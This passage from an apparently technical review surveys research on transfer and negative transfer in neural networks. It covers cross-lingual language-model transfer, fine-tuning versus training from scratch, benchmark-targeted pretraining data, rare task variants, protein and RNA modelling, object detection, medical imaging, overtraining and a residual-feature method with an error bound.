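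Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 of the 1,444 pairs directly. They estimated the rest with a random forest, a method that averages the scores of similar measured cases. Its inputs came from runs that needed less compute, in which they fine-tuned a multilingual model on one language and tracked its loss on the others. In cross-validation, the estimates explained 85 percent of the variation. But the measured pairs all come from ten languages with moderate or large amounts of text, while the estimates extend to languages such as Urdu and Pashto. A random forest can't predict a score below the worst one in its training data, so if interference were much worse for very distant pairs, the estimates would understate it.

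Across all pairs, the correlation between how much language A helped B and how much B helped A was −0.11, so transfer in one direction does not predict transfer in the other. Close relatives were an exception. French and Spanish helped each other about equally, as did Russian and Ukrainian, while Chinese and Farsi were lopsided. English was among the five best sources for 19 of 30 targets, more often than any other language.

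Interference weakened as models grew. Larger models had scores closer to zero for difficult pairs such as English to Chinese, and the benefit rose modestly for easy pairs such as Spanish to Portuguese. As with Gao and Chaudhari's image networks, the choice of target matters less for larger models.

Longpre and colleagues also fitted a law for the number of languages in the mix. To cover four times as many languages at the same loss, a model needs 1.4 times as many weights and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32 percent less per language. The total computation rises 3.8-fold, only about 4 percent less than the fourfold rise from training four separate models, each for a quarter of the languages.

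A smaller study supports the idea that the pattern of transfer depends on the languages rather than on model size. *ShapleyLaw* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divided the credit for each reduction in loss among the languages in the mix by averaging what each one adds to every possible group of the others. The resulting maps of how much each language helped each target language were almost identical for models of 50 million and 243 million weights, with a correlation of 0.989 even excluding each language's effect on itself. Like the map in *ATLAS*, they were asymmetric. Japanese helped Chinese far more than Spanish did, although neither belongs to the Chinese language family, because Japanese and Chinese share much of their vocabulary.

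Cao, Liu and colleagues also chose mixtures of ten languages using several methods, including the *ATLAS* method, and trained a model on each mixture. The *ATLAS* mixture gave a higher total loss (25.35) than equal shares of every language (24.44), while the mixture from their own method gave 24.11. The *ATLAS* law predicts the loss on unseen mixtures better when it includes separate coefficients for the most common languages in the mix, but fitting losses well is evidently not enough to pick a good mixture.

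Both maps describe joint training, where a model sees the source and target languages together from the start. They show which languages are compatible, but not how much target-language data it takes to redirect a model already pretrained on another language.

### When target text is plentiful

Longpre and colleagues took multilingual models that had trained on a trillion tokens in 420 languages and continued training them on a single language. For comparison, they trained models of the same size from scratch on that language. At 2 billion weights, the fine-tuned model was ahead at first, but the one trained from scratch overtook it after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language, and stayed ahead.

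Few developers have that much text in a single language. The pretraining mixture was 5 percent English and at most about 1.4 percent any other language, so even English received only about 50 billion tokens. The crossover came soonest for English, and the researchers do not settle why it differed between languages. They warn that the crossover point would change with a different pretraining mixture or a longer run.

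The Python study had found the same reversal at a much smaller scale. Networks with a million weights did better from scratch than after pretraining when they trained on more than 100 million characters of Python. The small fine-tuned networks still did worse when given 10 or even 100 times the data that a fresh network needs to nearly reach its best loss. Hernandez and colleagues named this ossification, as if pretraining had fixed the weights so firmly that they could no longer adapt well to new data.

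They didn't establish that the weights lose plasticity. They chose the learning rates and other settings for training from scratch on English and adjusted them little for fine-tuning, so better settings might have recovered the lost performance. They also allow that large networks might behave differently. The *ATLAS* result suggests that larger networks also have a crossover, but only with far more data. Longer pretraining might make the problem worse, and researchers have since tested this directly.

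Ossification is a problem for people with plenty of target data, but most people who fine-tune a model have little. In *ATLAS*, fine-tuning beat training from scratch for every language below 144 billion tokens. *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (2024) trained existing language models of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights further on up to about 100 billion tokens of Japanese. The largest gain came from the first 20 billion tokens, and smaller gains continued to the end. These models scored 8.4 to 17.4 points higher on average than Japanese models trained from scratch. The models trained from scratch came from other teams and had different designs and sizes, so the comparison reflects more than the effect of pretraining.

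The results for computation are similar. With 300 million characters of Python, fine-tuning reached a lower loss than training from scratch for the same amount of computation, not counting the computation used for pretraining. With about 30 times more Python, the best loss for a given amount of computation was about the same for both methods.

### Gentle in loss, steep in tokens

Whether these curves are steep depends on which axis one reads. The transfer gaps in Barnett's study differ by a factor of 15, from 0.166 to 2.570. Suppose a developer wants a loss within 0.5 of the floor, and pretraining is unlimited. The formula then gives the number of fine-tuning tokens as

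$$f = \left(\frac{G}{0.5}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

This comes to about 600,000 tokens for the fictional encyclopedia, 2,000 for the statistics textbook and three for the emails. The encyclopedia needs 300 times as many tokens as the textbook, though its gap is only twice as large, because the exponent $\beta$ is small and the loss falls very slowly as data are added. Getting the loss within 0.25 of the floor would multiply the encyclopedia's figure by 280.

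The 600,000 figure is a rough extrapolation from runs with at most 1,100 tokens, and the standard error in $\beta$ alone could raise or lower it about threefold. Barnett didn't train any model from scratch, so the study can't correct for how hard the encyclopedia is to learn in itself.

That correction is possible with the Python study, and the result is just as lopsided. At 300,000 characters of fine-tuning data, adding other code to the pretraining mix raises the saving, measured in effective data, less than fourfold. But if the law is extended down to a single character, the network pretrained with other code already does better than the text-only network does after all 300,000. By that extrapolation, the closer source reduces the data a developer has to collect by a factor of hundreds of thousands.

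The effect of distance looks small in the scores between languages, partly because the mixed models had tens of billions of tokens in the target language. With that much target text, a distant source language requires 20 percent more text and a nearer one 12 percent more. Distance matters most when target data are scarce, which is also where the fine-tuning curves are steepest.

These results cover a fairly narrow range of distances. Except for the genome, the language targets are things people write (code, emails, textbooks, foreign languages), and large collections of web text usually contain something like them. The only independent measure of distance, whether two languages share a script or a family, has too few levels to fit a curve to. The genome is far from anything people write, but it had so little structure for the model to learn that its small gap is not evidence about targets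 that are both distant and rich in structure.

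## Controlled experiments: language models on tasks unlike their pretraining text

Two mathematics problems can be alike in topic or in method. A question about dice and a question about seating plans have different topics, but the same trick may solve both. When a developer chooses training data, sharing the target's method matters more than sharing its topic, according to *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* by Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026).

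### Same topic or same method

They crossed two topics, probability and combinatorics (the mathematics of counting arrangements), with two methods, invariant reasoning and double counting, to make four sets of 500 problems. Invariant reasoning means finding a quantity that stays the same while everything else changes. Double counting means counting one collection in two ways and setting the results equal. For example, if every guest at a party reports how many hands they shook, the reports add up to twice the number of handshakes. A language model wrote the problems, then solved each one again with no hint about the method. A problem stayed in the set only if three other models agreed that these solutions used the intended method.

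The researchers fine-tuned five open language models on 450 worked solutions from one set and tested them on the others. When the target is probability problems that call for invariants, for example, the same-method source is combinatorics problems that call for invariants, and the same-topic source is probability problems that call for double counting. Each set served once as the target, once as the same-method source and once as the same-topic source, so the average difference between the two kinds of source can't come from one set having better problems. The table shows the percentage of target problems solved, averaged over the four targets.

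| Model | Before fine-tuning | After same-method training | After same-topic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.6 | 42.5 | 26.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 | 15.3 | 4.9 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 2.0 | 19.3 | 9.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.7 | 13.2 | 4.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.8 | 11.7 | 3.6 |

Same-method training beat same-topic training in all 20 combinations of model and target, by 10.8 points on average. For Qwen, same-topic training was worse than no fine-tuning on every target. A second experiment crossed number theory and geometry with two other methods, and same-method training again won in every case, by 14.3 points on average.

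The other four models started near zero. Goudarzi and colleagues warn that these scores may reflect the prompt format and the way they extracted answers, as well as a lack of mathematical knowledge. Part of each gain may therefore come from practice with the format. Both sources provide that practice, so the difference between their gains is better evidence than the gains themselves.

The gap between same-method and same-topic training also grew with the amount of training data, though this test used only one run per condition. With 150 examples, same-method training added 9.7 points to the untuned score and same-topic training added 2.2. With 450 examples, they added 13.3 and 1.9, so tripling the same-topic data did not improve the score.

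A developer who chose a source by text similarity would have picked the same-topic problems, which were the wrong choice. For each target problem, the researchers found the most similar source problem, using a model that turns each problem statement into a list of numbers. The average similarity was 0.739 for same-topic sources and 0.705 for same-method sources in the first experiment, and 0.727 and 0.544 in the second. The nearest-match distance that Mensink and colleagues used for images had at least pointed in the right direction. However, the comparison here covered only the problem statements, while the models trained on worked solutions. A similarity measure that included the solutions might have ranked the sources correctly without any transfer results.

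The models never trained on the target itself, so the experiment ranks sources but doesn't measure redirection cost.

### Choosing pretraining text for a benchmark

A developer who knows the target in advance can choose the pretraining text to suit it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) tests this with a method that ranks web documents by similarity to a benchmark's example questions. A document scores highly if it is among the closest matches for any single question. The researchers scored 10 million documents this way, trained a small classifier to extend the scores to a collection of 24 trillion tokens, and kept the top tenth. They pretrained a model with 7 billion weights on 140 billion tokens of the selected text, once for each of ten benchmarks and once for all ten together.

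Four of the benchmarks show the pattern. MMLU has exam questions in many subjects, and TriviaQA has trivia questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, and in WinoGrande it picks which of two things a sentence refers to. The figures are percentages, and the last column is the average over all ten benchmarks.

| Text chosen for | MMLU | TriviaQA | HellaSwag | WinoGrande | Average of ten |
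|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 53.0 | 25.3 | 50.8 | 69.7 | 56.9 |
| TriviaQA | 42.2 | 48.8 | 50.4 | 65.7 | 58.7 |
| HellaSwag | 28.7 | 15.6 | 61.5 | 69.0 | 54.1 |
| WinoGrande | 27.7 | 21.7 | 59.8 | 72.2 | 54.6 |
| All ten | 48.9 | 40.4 | 59.9 | 71.0 | 62.3 |

The model scored highest, or tied for highest, on each benchmark when trained on the text chosen for that benchmark. Training on the text chosen for WinoGrande left it at 27.7 percent on MMLU, where guessing among four options gives 25. Unfiltered text gave an average of 56.0, and five of the ten single-benchmark selections gave lower averages.

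Training on unfiltered text took 4.7 times as much computation to reach the same average score as training on text chosen for all ten benchmarks. The ratio ranged from 1.8 on WinoGrande to 10.4 on a set of easy science questions. A model of a given size and computing budget can therefore look strong or weak depending on whether the developer chose its training text with the test in mind.

Selecting text for a range of targets did much less damage to other tasks. In a longer run, text chosen for the ten benchmarks gave a score of 44.2 on 39 others, compared with 46.3 for a good general-purpose filter. Text chosen for those 39 gave 65.0 on the original ten, slightly above the general filter's 64.8. Broader text also worked better with larger computing budgets, and the best share of documents to keep rose from 3 percent to 30 percent when the budget grew a thousandfold.

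### Rare versions of common tasks

Some tasks appear far more often in pretraining text than others that take the same steps. Two 2023 studies used such pairs to test how much language models depend on having seen a task before. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, and on multiplying by 7/5 and adding 31, which has no particular use. Given 328, GPT-4 correctly answered 622.4 for the temperature formula but gave 457.6 for the other, where the correct answer is 490.2. Over the whole test, it was right 33 percent of the time on the familiar formula and never on the unfamiliar one. GPT-4 also decoded 82 percent of messages that shifted each letter by one place in the alphabet and 76 percent with a shift of three, but only 2 percent with a shift of two.

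In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) built eleven such pairs. One paired ordinary addition with addition in base 9, where 45 plus 27 is 73. To check that a model had understood the changed rule, they also asked it an easier question, such as which number comes next. On most of the altered tasks, the models did better than guessing but far worse than on the originals. For addition, giving up to 16 worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap, but the improvement leveled off before the gap closed.

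The models added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which are more common in text, than in bases 9 and 11, which are numerically closer to base 10. But with guitar tunings, scores generally fell as the tuning moved further from the standard one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the paired tasks may not be equally hard. For example, base 11 needs an extra digit, and sums in base 9 are longer on average.

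Models that reason at length before answering mostly closed this kind of gap. In a follow-up to *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) ran some of the same tests on OpenAI's o1, an early model of this type. It did about equally well on the common and rare versions, but the gap came back on harder problems, such as sorting words that all begin with the same letter into reverse alphabetical order. The rare version could also take more computation even when accuracy was nearly the same. o1 formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 100 percent accuracy and from the second letters with 99.9 percent, but it used far more reasoning tokens for the second letters. Unlike the computation for fine-tuning, this extra computation is needed every time the model answers.

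*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) moved much further from ordinary text. It gave GPT-5.4 and four other models 80 programming problems to solve in Python, in JavaScript, and in five languages designed to be awkward. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, and Whitespace programs consist entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The prompt included the language's documentation. The table shows the number of public code repositories for each language and the best score that any model achieved with any prompting method.

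| Language | Public repositories | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

Three worked examples in the prompt raised the scores by only 0.8 points on average. Letting the models run their code and correct it up to five times helped a little more and produced the 11.2 percent score. Among the five odd languages, the scores don't follow the number of repositories, though the best result is only nine problems solved out of 80. These languages are also hard for people, so the results reflect both unfamiliarity and difficulty.

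A model's score on such problems depends on the tools it can use. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) tested six coding agents, which can write files and run programs, on four of the same languages. Metaprogramming means writing a program that writes another program, so an agent can do most of its work in a language it knows. The agents' scores varied several times more on the unfamiliar languages than on a composite of ordinary benchmarks. Agents that perform similarly on familiar work can therefore differ widely in how well they work around an unfamiliar language.

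### A low score and a high cost

None of these tests involved training a model on the rare task. A model that scores near zero without training might need 50 examples to learn the task, or 50 million. Finding out requires training it and counting the examples it needs.

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) tested whether language models could extend arithmetic to the number zero. They pretrained a model with 124 million weights on English web text from which they had removed arithmetic, then trained it on 10,000 sums with single-digit numbers, such as 4 + 9 − 8 + 8 = 13. Zero appeared only as the last digit of answers such as 10. They tested the model on problems like 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0. It failed, as did the same network without pretraining and two open models with about a billion weights.

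When the training set included 64 problems involving zero, the pretrained model got more than 60 percent of the test problems right on a task that had looked out of reach. With 1,024 such problems, it got more than 90 percent right. Training still took many steps, because the model went through the whole training set about 160 times.

The network without pretraining also learned, but it needed about twice as many examples containing zero to reach the same accuracy. By that measure, English pretraining gave only a small head start. In the Python experiments, the effective data transferred was hundreds of times the fine-tuning data when Python data was scarce. The new concept took few examples to learn with or without pretraining, so a pretrained model learning a task from few examples doesn't by itself show that pretraining supplied much of the ability.

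Zeng, Griffiths and Lake also held out each of the other digits in turn. The model did best when the missing digit was in the middle of the range and worst when it was zero or nine. In base 8, it did worst with zero and seven. The researchers suggest that the model can fill a gap between familiar digits more easily than it can extend the range.

Sometimes a few examples in the prompt make a large difference. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tested Qwen3-VL, an open model with 32 billion weights, on sets of pictures, about two-thirds of them counterfactual. With 16 worked examples, the model's accuracy rose from 23.5 to 48.3 percent at counting and from 83.2 to 96.4 percent at identifying shapes.

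Fine-tuning can also fix a failure only narrowly. In *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025), a GPT-4o model fine-tuned to count the letter "r" failed on 0.74 percent of new words, but it failed on 12.61 percent of words when asked to count "a". A version tuned on "a" failed on 0.44 percent of words for "a" and 8.42 percent for "r". Measuring how much fine-tuning one letter takes would therefore understate how much a model needs to learn to count letters in general.

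Training sometimes fails to teach the new task. *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) gave models a premise that contradicts what they learned in pretraining. A model has to use the premise when it bears on the question and rely on its stored knowledge when it doesn't. Fine-tuned models learned shortcuts instead, and didn't do well on all three parts of the test. Fine-tuning quickly reached 100 percent on a control task with no conflict, so fine-tuning itself wasn't the problem. Mixing examples of the conflict into pretraining brought the score on even the weakest part close to 100 percent. This is better evidence that a model is hard to redirect than any score measured without training on the task, because the network could learn the skill but fine-tuning didn't teach it. Another way of fine-tuning might still succeed.

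### From text to proteins and RNA

Biological sequences are further from English than any of these puzzles, and they have plenty of structure to learn, unlike the cat genome in Barnett's study. *Designing RNAs with Language Models* (2026) took a model pretrained on text, replaced its input and output layers with smaller ones, and trained it to design RNA molecules that fold into a given shape. An identical network with random starting weights learned more slowly and ended with worse designs. English may also help with matching DNA to proteins. In *Find Central Dogma Again* (2025), a small model trained on English as well as DNA and protein sequences scored 0.69 on one such test, against 0.58 for a model trained only on the sequences. On another test the scores were 0.67 and 0.63.

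Lu, Bau and Jin (2026), in *RumiFold*, taught a general chat model, Qwen3-8B, to predict the three-dimensional shape of proteins. They froze the model and trained about 700 million added weights on 1.6 million protein structures. On a standard test, its predictions had a TM-score of 0.840, against 0.832 for a specialist network of similar trained size. TM-score measures how well two shapes match, with a maximum of 1. After further training, the model scored 0.683 on a test of predicting what proteins do, up from 0.110 for the original Qwen3-8B. The untrained score greatly understated what the model could learn, but the main training stages alone took about three weeks on eight GPUs. A separate network, already pretrained on proteins, also helped by turning each amino acid into numbers for the chat model.

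Some of the language model's mechanisms seem to have carried over. A small group of its attention heads, the parts that let one position in a sequence use information from others, tracked which amino acids touch each other in the folded protein. Some of these heads also matched repeated words in the original model.

Lu and colleagues compared pretrained weights with random ones to find out how much text pretraining contributed. Pretraining helped in their setup, which froze the base model and trained only the added weights. This setup favors pretraining because a frozen random network can't improve, so the added weights have to make up for it. The result may therefore not carry over to full fine-tuning.

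## Observed harm: pretrained models that do worse than a fresh start

Lu and colleagues compared frozen networks. In a stricter test, where the fresh network trains every layer on the target data for as long as it needs, pretrained models sometimes do worse than the fresh one.

Wang and colleagues define negative transfer by comparing one training algorithm with and without the source data. They also prove that a definition comparing the best possible algorithm with the source data to the best possible algorithm without them would be useless. The best algorithm with the source data could never do worse, because an algorithm can ignore those data. Harm therefore always depends on the training method as well as the pair of tasks.

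Their experiments vary the tasks and the method separately. The source was Amazon product pictures in 31 categories of office object, and the target was digital camera photographs of the same categories. They added noise, rotations or flips to a fixed share of the source pictures, and gave random labels to a separately drawn share of the same size. They then used a standard method called DANN to train one network on both sets while pushing its features to be similar for both. The table shows the negative transfer gap in points of accuracy, where a positive number means the source data lowered accuracy.

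| Share of target photographs with labels | No corruption | 30% corrupted | 70% corrupted | 90% corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −73.7 | −37.3 | −17.2 | −9.7 |
| 10% | −28.4 | −4.4 | 1.2 | 18.4 |
| 30% | −1.5 | 6.5 | 8.9 | 28.4 |
| 50% | 4.6 | 12.1 | 18.8 | 23.2 |

With half the target labeled, the gap grew steadily, by about 2 points for every tenth of the source that was corrupted. With less labeled data, the growth was less even. Wrong labels seem to have caused most of the harm. In a test on two very similar sets of photographs, the source still improved results by 6.5 points when every source picture was corrupted but the labels were left intact.

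They then added a gate, a small network that estimates how likely each source example is to belong to the target and gives unlikely ones little weight. With half the target labeled, the gaps became −4.1, −1.7, −0.8 and −1.2, so the harm disappeared at every level of corruption. All these networks, including the baseline, started from ImageNet weights, so the experiment measures the harm from an extra source, not from pretraining.

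### Object detection

For years, developers built object detectors by starting from a network trained to classify ImageNet pictures. In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) tested whether this was necessary, using COCO, a set of 118,000 everyday photographs in which the detector has to draw a box around each object. They scored detectors by average precision, out of 100. After 180,000 training steps, a usual length for fine-tuning, the pretrained detector scored 40.3 and the one trained from scratch scored 36.8. After 540,000 steps, the pretrained detector scored 41.1 and the one trained from scratch scored 41.3.

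They then cut the number of photographs, choosing the training settings to suit the pretrained detector each time:

| Training photographs | Pretrained | From scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 118,000 | 41.1 | 41.3 |
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 26.0 | 25.9 |
| 3,500 | 16.0 | 9.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.9 | 3.5 |

Pretraining reduced the number of training steps at every dataset size, but it reduced the number of examples needed only when the dataset was small. The pretrained detector did slightly better with 1,000 photographs than the fresh one did with 3,500, so the effective data transferred was a little over 2,500 photographs. By 10,000 photographs it was close to zero. The fresh detector needed roughly as much computation as pretraining and fine-tuning together, so pretraining saved little computation overall.

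ImageNet labels record what is in a picture but not where it is. When He and colleagues counted only boxes that fit their objects closely, the fresh detectors beat the pretrained ones by about a point. The fresh network also caught up without any extra training at finding people's joints, another task that depends on exact positions. Both results are consistent with pretraining helping less when the tasks are less similar.

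These results are mostly ties. In *Rethinking Pre-training and Self-training*, Zoph, Ghiasi and colleagues (2020) found a clear loss on the same target when they used stronger data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images to give the network more variety. With simple flips and crops, pretraining added 0.3 points. With the strongest augmentation, it lowered the score by 1.0 point, to 43.3 from the 44.3 reached from scratch, although both detectors trained until they stopped improving.

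The loss from pretraining again depended on the amount of target data. Pretraining added 2.6 points with a fifth of the photographs but subtracted 0.8 with half of them. A better pretrained network, which had also learned from 300 million unlabeled pictures, added 5.2 points with a fifth of the photographs but still subtracted 0.5 with all of them.

Zoph and colleagues then used the same ImageNet pictures for self-training. A detector trained on COCO drew boxes on the pictures, and a second detector trained on those boxes together with the human-drawn ones. This added 1.3 points in the setting where pretraining had lowered the score by 1.0. Pretraining on ImageNet without its labels also hurt, so the category labels weren't the problem. Because the same pictures helped in self-training, it is hard to blame the loss from pretraining on the distance between ImageNet and COCO alone.

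### Medical images

ImageNet photographs usually have one obvious subject, whereas doctors diagnose diabetic eye disease from tiny red dots on photographs of the retina. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) compared weights pretrained on ImageNet with random starting weights on about 200,000 retinal photographs and a similar number of chest X-rays. On the retinal photographs, pretraining raised the AUROC of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, from 96.4 to 96.7 percent, and four much smaller networks gained at most 0.1 percentage points. On the X-rays, pretraining helped all five networks detect edema (excess fluid) but made four of them worse at detecting consolidation, where fluid or other matter fills part of the lung. Many of these differences were about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

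With 5,000 retinal photographs, pretraining raised ResNet-50's score from 92.2 to 94.6 percent, but it raised a smaller network's score only from 93.6 to 93.9 percent. Some of the apparent benefit of pretraining therefore came from using a network too large for the data.

Raghu and colleagues also found that training was much faster from random weights that had the same scaling as the pretrained ones but none of their features. Features were reused mostly in the lowest layers. Fine-tuning in fewer steps is therefore weak evidence that the new task uses anything the network learned from the old one, which is a problem for any measure of how hard it is to redirect a model that relies on training time.

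Researchers in medical imaging have since pretrained models on data closer to the target task. CheXzero was trained on hundreds of thousands of chest X-rays and their written reports. *Foundation Models for Medical Imaging* (2026) reports that it can detect several conditions in X-rays from other datasets with an AUROC of about 0.95, without any labeled examples of those conditions. Even these models don't always suit a particular hospital. *Data Scaling Laws for Radiology Foundation Models* (2025) reports that a model further pretrained on as few as 30,000 of a center's own X-rays can outperform openly available models.

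ImageNet weights still help when labels are scarce and the images are in color. *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?* (2025) found that, on 2,264 color photographs of the retina, pretrained networks were on average 10.7 points more accurate than fresh ones at grading a complication of diabetes. General pretraining was enough, so the task did not need a specialist model with more than 300 million weights. The case for using ImageNet weights on gray-scale scans is weaker, and *Transfer or Self-Supervised?* (2024) attributes the inconsistent results to a poor match between ImageNet features and such images.

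Some claims of negative transfer are made without comparing the pretrained model with one trained from scratch. In *Transfer Risk Map*, Duan, Yang and colleagues (2025) call negative transfer common in medical segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. Their method uses LEEP to estimate how hard each pixel is to transfer and weights the training loss accordingly. It improved brain segmentation by 1.8 percent on one dataset and 4.4 percent on another, compared with ordinary fine-tuning of a partly frozen network. Because they trained no network from scratch, the results show that the method improves fine-tuning, but not whether there was any negative transfer to avoid.

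### Too much pretraining

Longer pretraining can also make a model harder to fine-tune, even when the target stays the same. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied OLMo-1B, an open language model with a billion weights whose developers saved copies throughout pretraining. They fine-tuned these copies on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations for training helpful assistants, and chose the best learning rate (the size of the training steps) for each.

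Before fine-tuning, copies of the model with more pretraining were always better. After fine-tuning, the copy pretrained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3 percent lower on following instructions than the copy pretrained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2 percent lower on some reasoning and knowledge tests. This put it level with a copy pretrained on 1.5 trillion tokens. When the copies were instead fine-tuned to answer questions about pictures, the score on the new task kept rising with longer pretraining, but some older abilities got worse.

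Models with 7 billion weights showed no such harm up to 3 trillion tokens of pretraining. At that point they had seen about 430 tokens per weight, compared with about 3,000 for the 1-billion-weight model. The harm began at about 2.5 trillion tokens in the smaller model, so if that ratio is what matters, it would begin at about 17 trillion in the larger ones. Springer and colleagues leave open whether larger models would show the harm at all.

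Copies saved during a single run also differ in their learning rate, which could skew the comparison. To rule this out, the researchers pretrained their own models, with 15 to 90 million weights, on between 4 and 128 billion tokens, and brought the learning rate down to zero each time. They then added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer a model had pretrained, the more the noise damaged its ability to predict ordinary web text. With more pretraining, the error after adding noise first fell, because the model improved faster than its sensitivity grew, and then rose as the growing sensitivity outweighed the improvement. With more noise, the error began to rise after less pretraining.

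Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate gave the same pattern. A smaller learning rate reduces the damage but can leave the new task less well learned. At the rate that worked best for the new task, longer pretraining eventually increased error on that task for two of six datasets, and it worsened the model's predictions of web text for four. Much of the harm was therefore forgetting, and only some was difficulty learning the new task.

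Their theory uses a linear network with two layers, each a matrix with $d$ rows and columns. The pretraining task consists of separate features with strengths $\sigma_1 > \sigma_2 > \dots$, and the network learns them one at a time, strongest first. If noise with variance $\gamma^2$ then hits every weight, learning feature $n$ changes the expected pretraining loss, in the idealized case, by

$$\underbrace{-\sigma_n^2}_{\text{task learned better}} + \underbrace{2d\gamma^2\sigma_n}_{\text{more weights for noise to act on}}$$

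Suppose $d$ is 100 and $\gamma$ is 0.1, so the second term is $2\sigma_n$. Learning a feature of strength 3 lowers the loss by 9 and adds 6, a net decrease of 3. Learning a feature of strength 1 lowers it by 1 and adds 2, a net increase of 1. Pretraining learns the weak features last, so from some point on each new one raises the loss.

The fine-tuning analysis assumes that the new task has the same features with different strengths $\tau_n$. Learning feature $n$ during pretraining lowers the pretraining loss by $\sigma_n^2$, but fine-tuning then moves its strength to $\tau_n$, which adds $(\tau_n - \sigma_n)^2$ to that loss. If the strengths are positive and $\tau_n$ is more than twice $\sigma_n$, the pretraining loss ends up higher than if the feature had never been learned. A penalty that holds the weights near their pretrained values delays this harm but makes the model fit the new task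 less well.

This theory explains forgetting but not slow learning. In the model, fine-tuning can't create a feature that pretraining never learned, so the error left on the new task is the sum of $\tau_n^2$ over those missing features. Longer pretraining makes that sum smaller, so the lower instruction-following scores of OLMo-1B need another explanation, perhaps one closer to the ossification that Hernandez and colleagues saw when they fine-tuned small networks on Python. Researchers have studied such loss of plasticity mostly in small networks and reinforcement learning agents.

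The baseline here is a copy with less pretraining. A billion-weight network trained from scratch only on the conversations would surely do far worse than any of the copies.

### Losing to the starting score

Fine-tuning can make very small language models worse at the task they are being trained for. In *The Fine-Tuning Trap*, Nair and Tao (2026) fine-tuned five open models on 10,000 math word problems, comparing full fine-tuning with LoRA, which freezes the network and trains only small added matrices. The table shows the percentage of problems solved on a test from the same collection as the training data.

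| Model | Weights | Before fine-tuning | After full fine-tuning | After LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 | 135 million | 6.0 | 4.8 | 6.0 |
| SmolLM2 | 360 million | 11.5 | 9.2 | 14.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 500 million | 25.0 | 35.6 | 36.0 |
| OLMo | 1 billion | 7.0 | 10.4 | 6.8 |
| Gemma | 2 billion | 18.5 | 24.2 | 22.1 |

Full fine-tuning left the two smallest models below their starting scores. Nair and Tao call this negative transfer, but their baseline, the model before fine-tuning, is already pretrained. A network of the same size trained from scratch on 10,000 word problems would probably solve almost none of them. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, both fine-tuned models may well show positive transfer.

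The evidence that size is the cause is also weak. The gaps are small, and full fine-tuning used the same learning rate for all the models, so a better one might have closed them. On SVAMP, a separate test of word problems, full fine-tuning lowered Qwen2.5's score from 2.33 percent to zero. The same model solved over a third of the GSM8K problems, which generally take more steps, so the SVAMP scores probably reflect answer format as much as arithmetic ability.

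Ordinary fine-tuning can also fall short because some of what a model already knows interferes with learning the new task. Jiang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Graceful Forgetting in Generative Language Models*, tried to remove such knowledge from Llama3.2-1B during fine-tuning. They collected the model's answers to questions from other subjects and estimated how far learning each answer would pull the weights away from values that suit the new task, counting more heavily the weights that matter most to that task. They then trained the model on the new task and, after every seven examples, made it unlearn one of the most conflicting answers by raising the loss on it.

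Unlearning answers from a mixture of the other subjects improved all five target tasks. Accuracy on math problems rose from 19.7 to 21.1 percent and on psychology questions from 46.4 to 50.1 percent. Unlearning a single subject was less reliable. Accuracy on dental questions fell by about 4 percent in relative terms when the model unlearned psychology and by 5 percent when it unlearned elementary science. The largest gain for mathematics, 10 percent, came from unlearning dental answers. Dental knowledge seems unlikely to interfere with arithmetic, so unlearning may work partly by restraining training in general, not by removing specific knowledge. Jiang and colleagues compare everything with ordinary fine-tuning, so their results show that pretraining brought some harmful knowledge along with the useful kind, but not whether pretraining did harm overall.

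### A second path beside the old features

By 2020, Zhang and colleagues could already review about fifty methods for overcoming negative transfer. Most offered no proof that they would work. Xu, Nakada and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Feature Integration Is Sufficient to Prevent Negative Transfer*, propose one with a guarantee. Their method, REFINE, keeps the pretrained network frozen and trains a small new network next to it on the raw input. An output layer then combines the two:

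$$g(x) = v^\top f(x) + u\,h(x)$$

Here $f(x)$ is the list of $p$ pretrained features, $h(x)$ is the output of the new network, and $v$ and $u$ are weights. If these features are useless, $h$ can learn the whole target, as a network trained from scratch would. If they are good, $h$ only has to learn what they miss.

Xu and colleagues prove that, leaving out constants and logarithms, the expected error after $n$ target examples is at most

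$$\rho^{\frac{2d}{2\beta+d}}\; n^{-\frac{2\beta}{2\beta+d}} + \frac{p}{n}$$

where $d$ is the number of input dimensions, $\beta$ measures how smooth the target function is, and $\rho$ is the size of the part that no weighted sum of the old features can express. The first term is the price of learning that missing part. The second is the price of fitting one weight per old feature. When the features are useless, $\rho$ isn't small, and the error falls with $n$ at the best rate that any learner can achieve from scratch.

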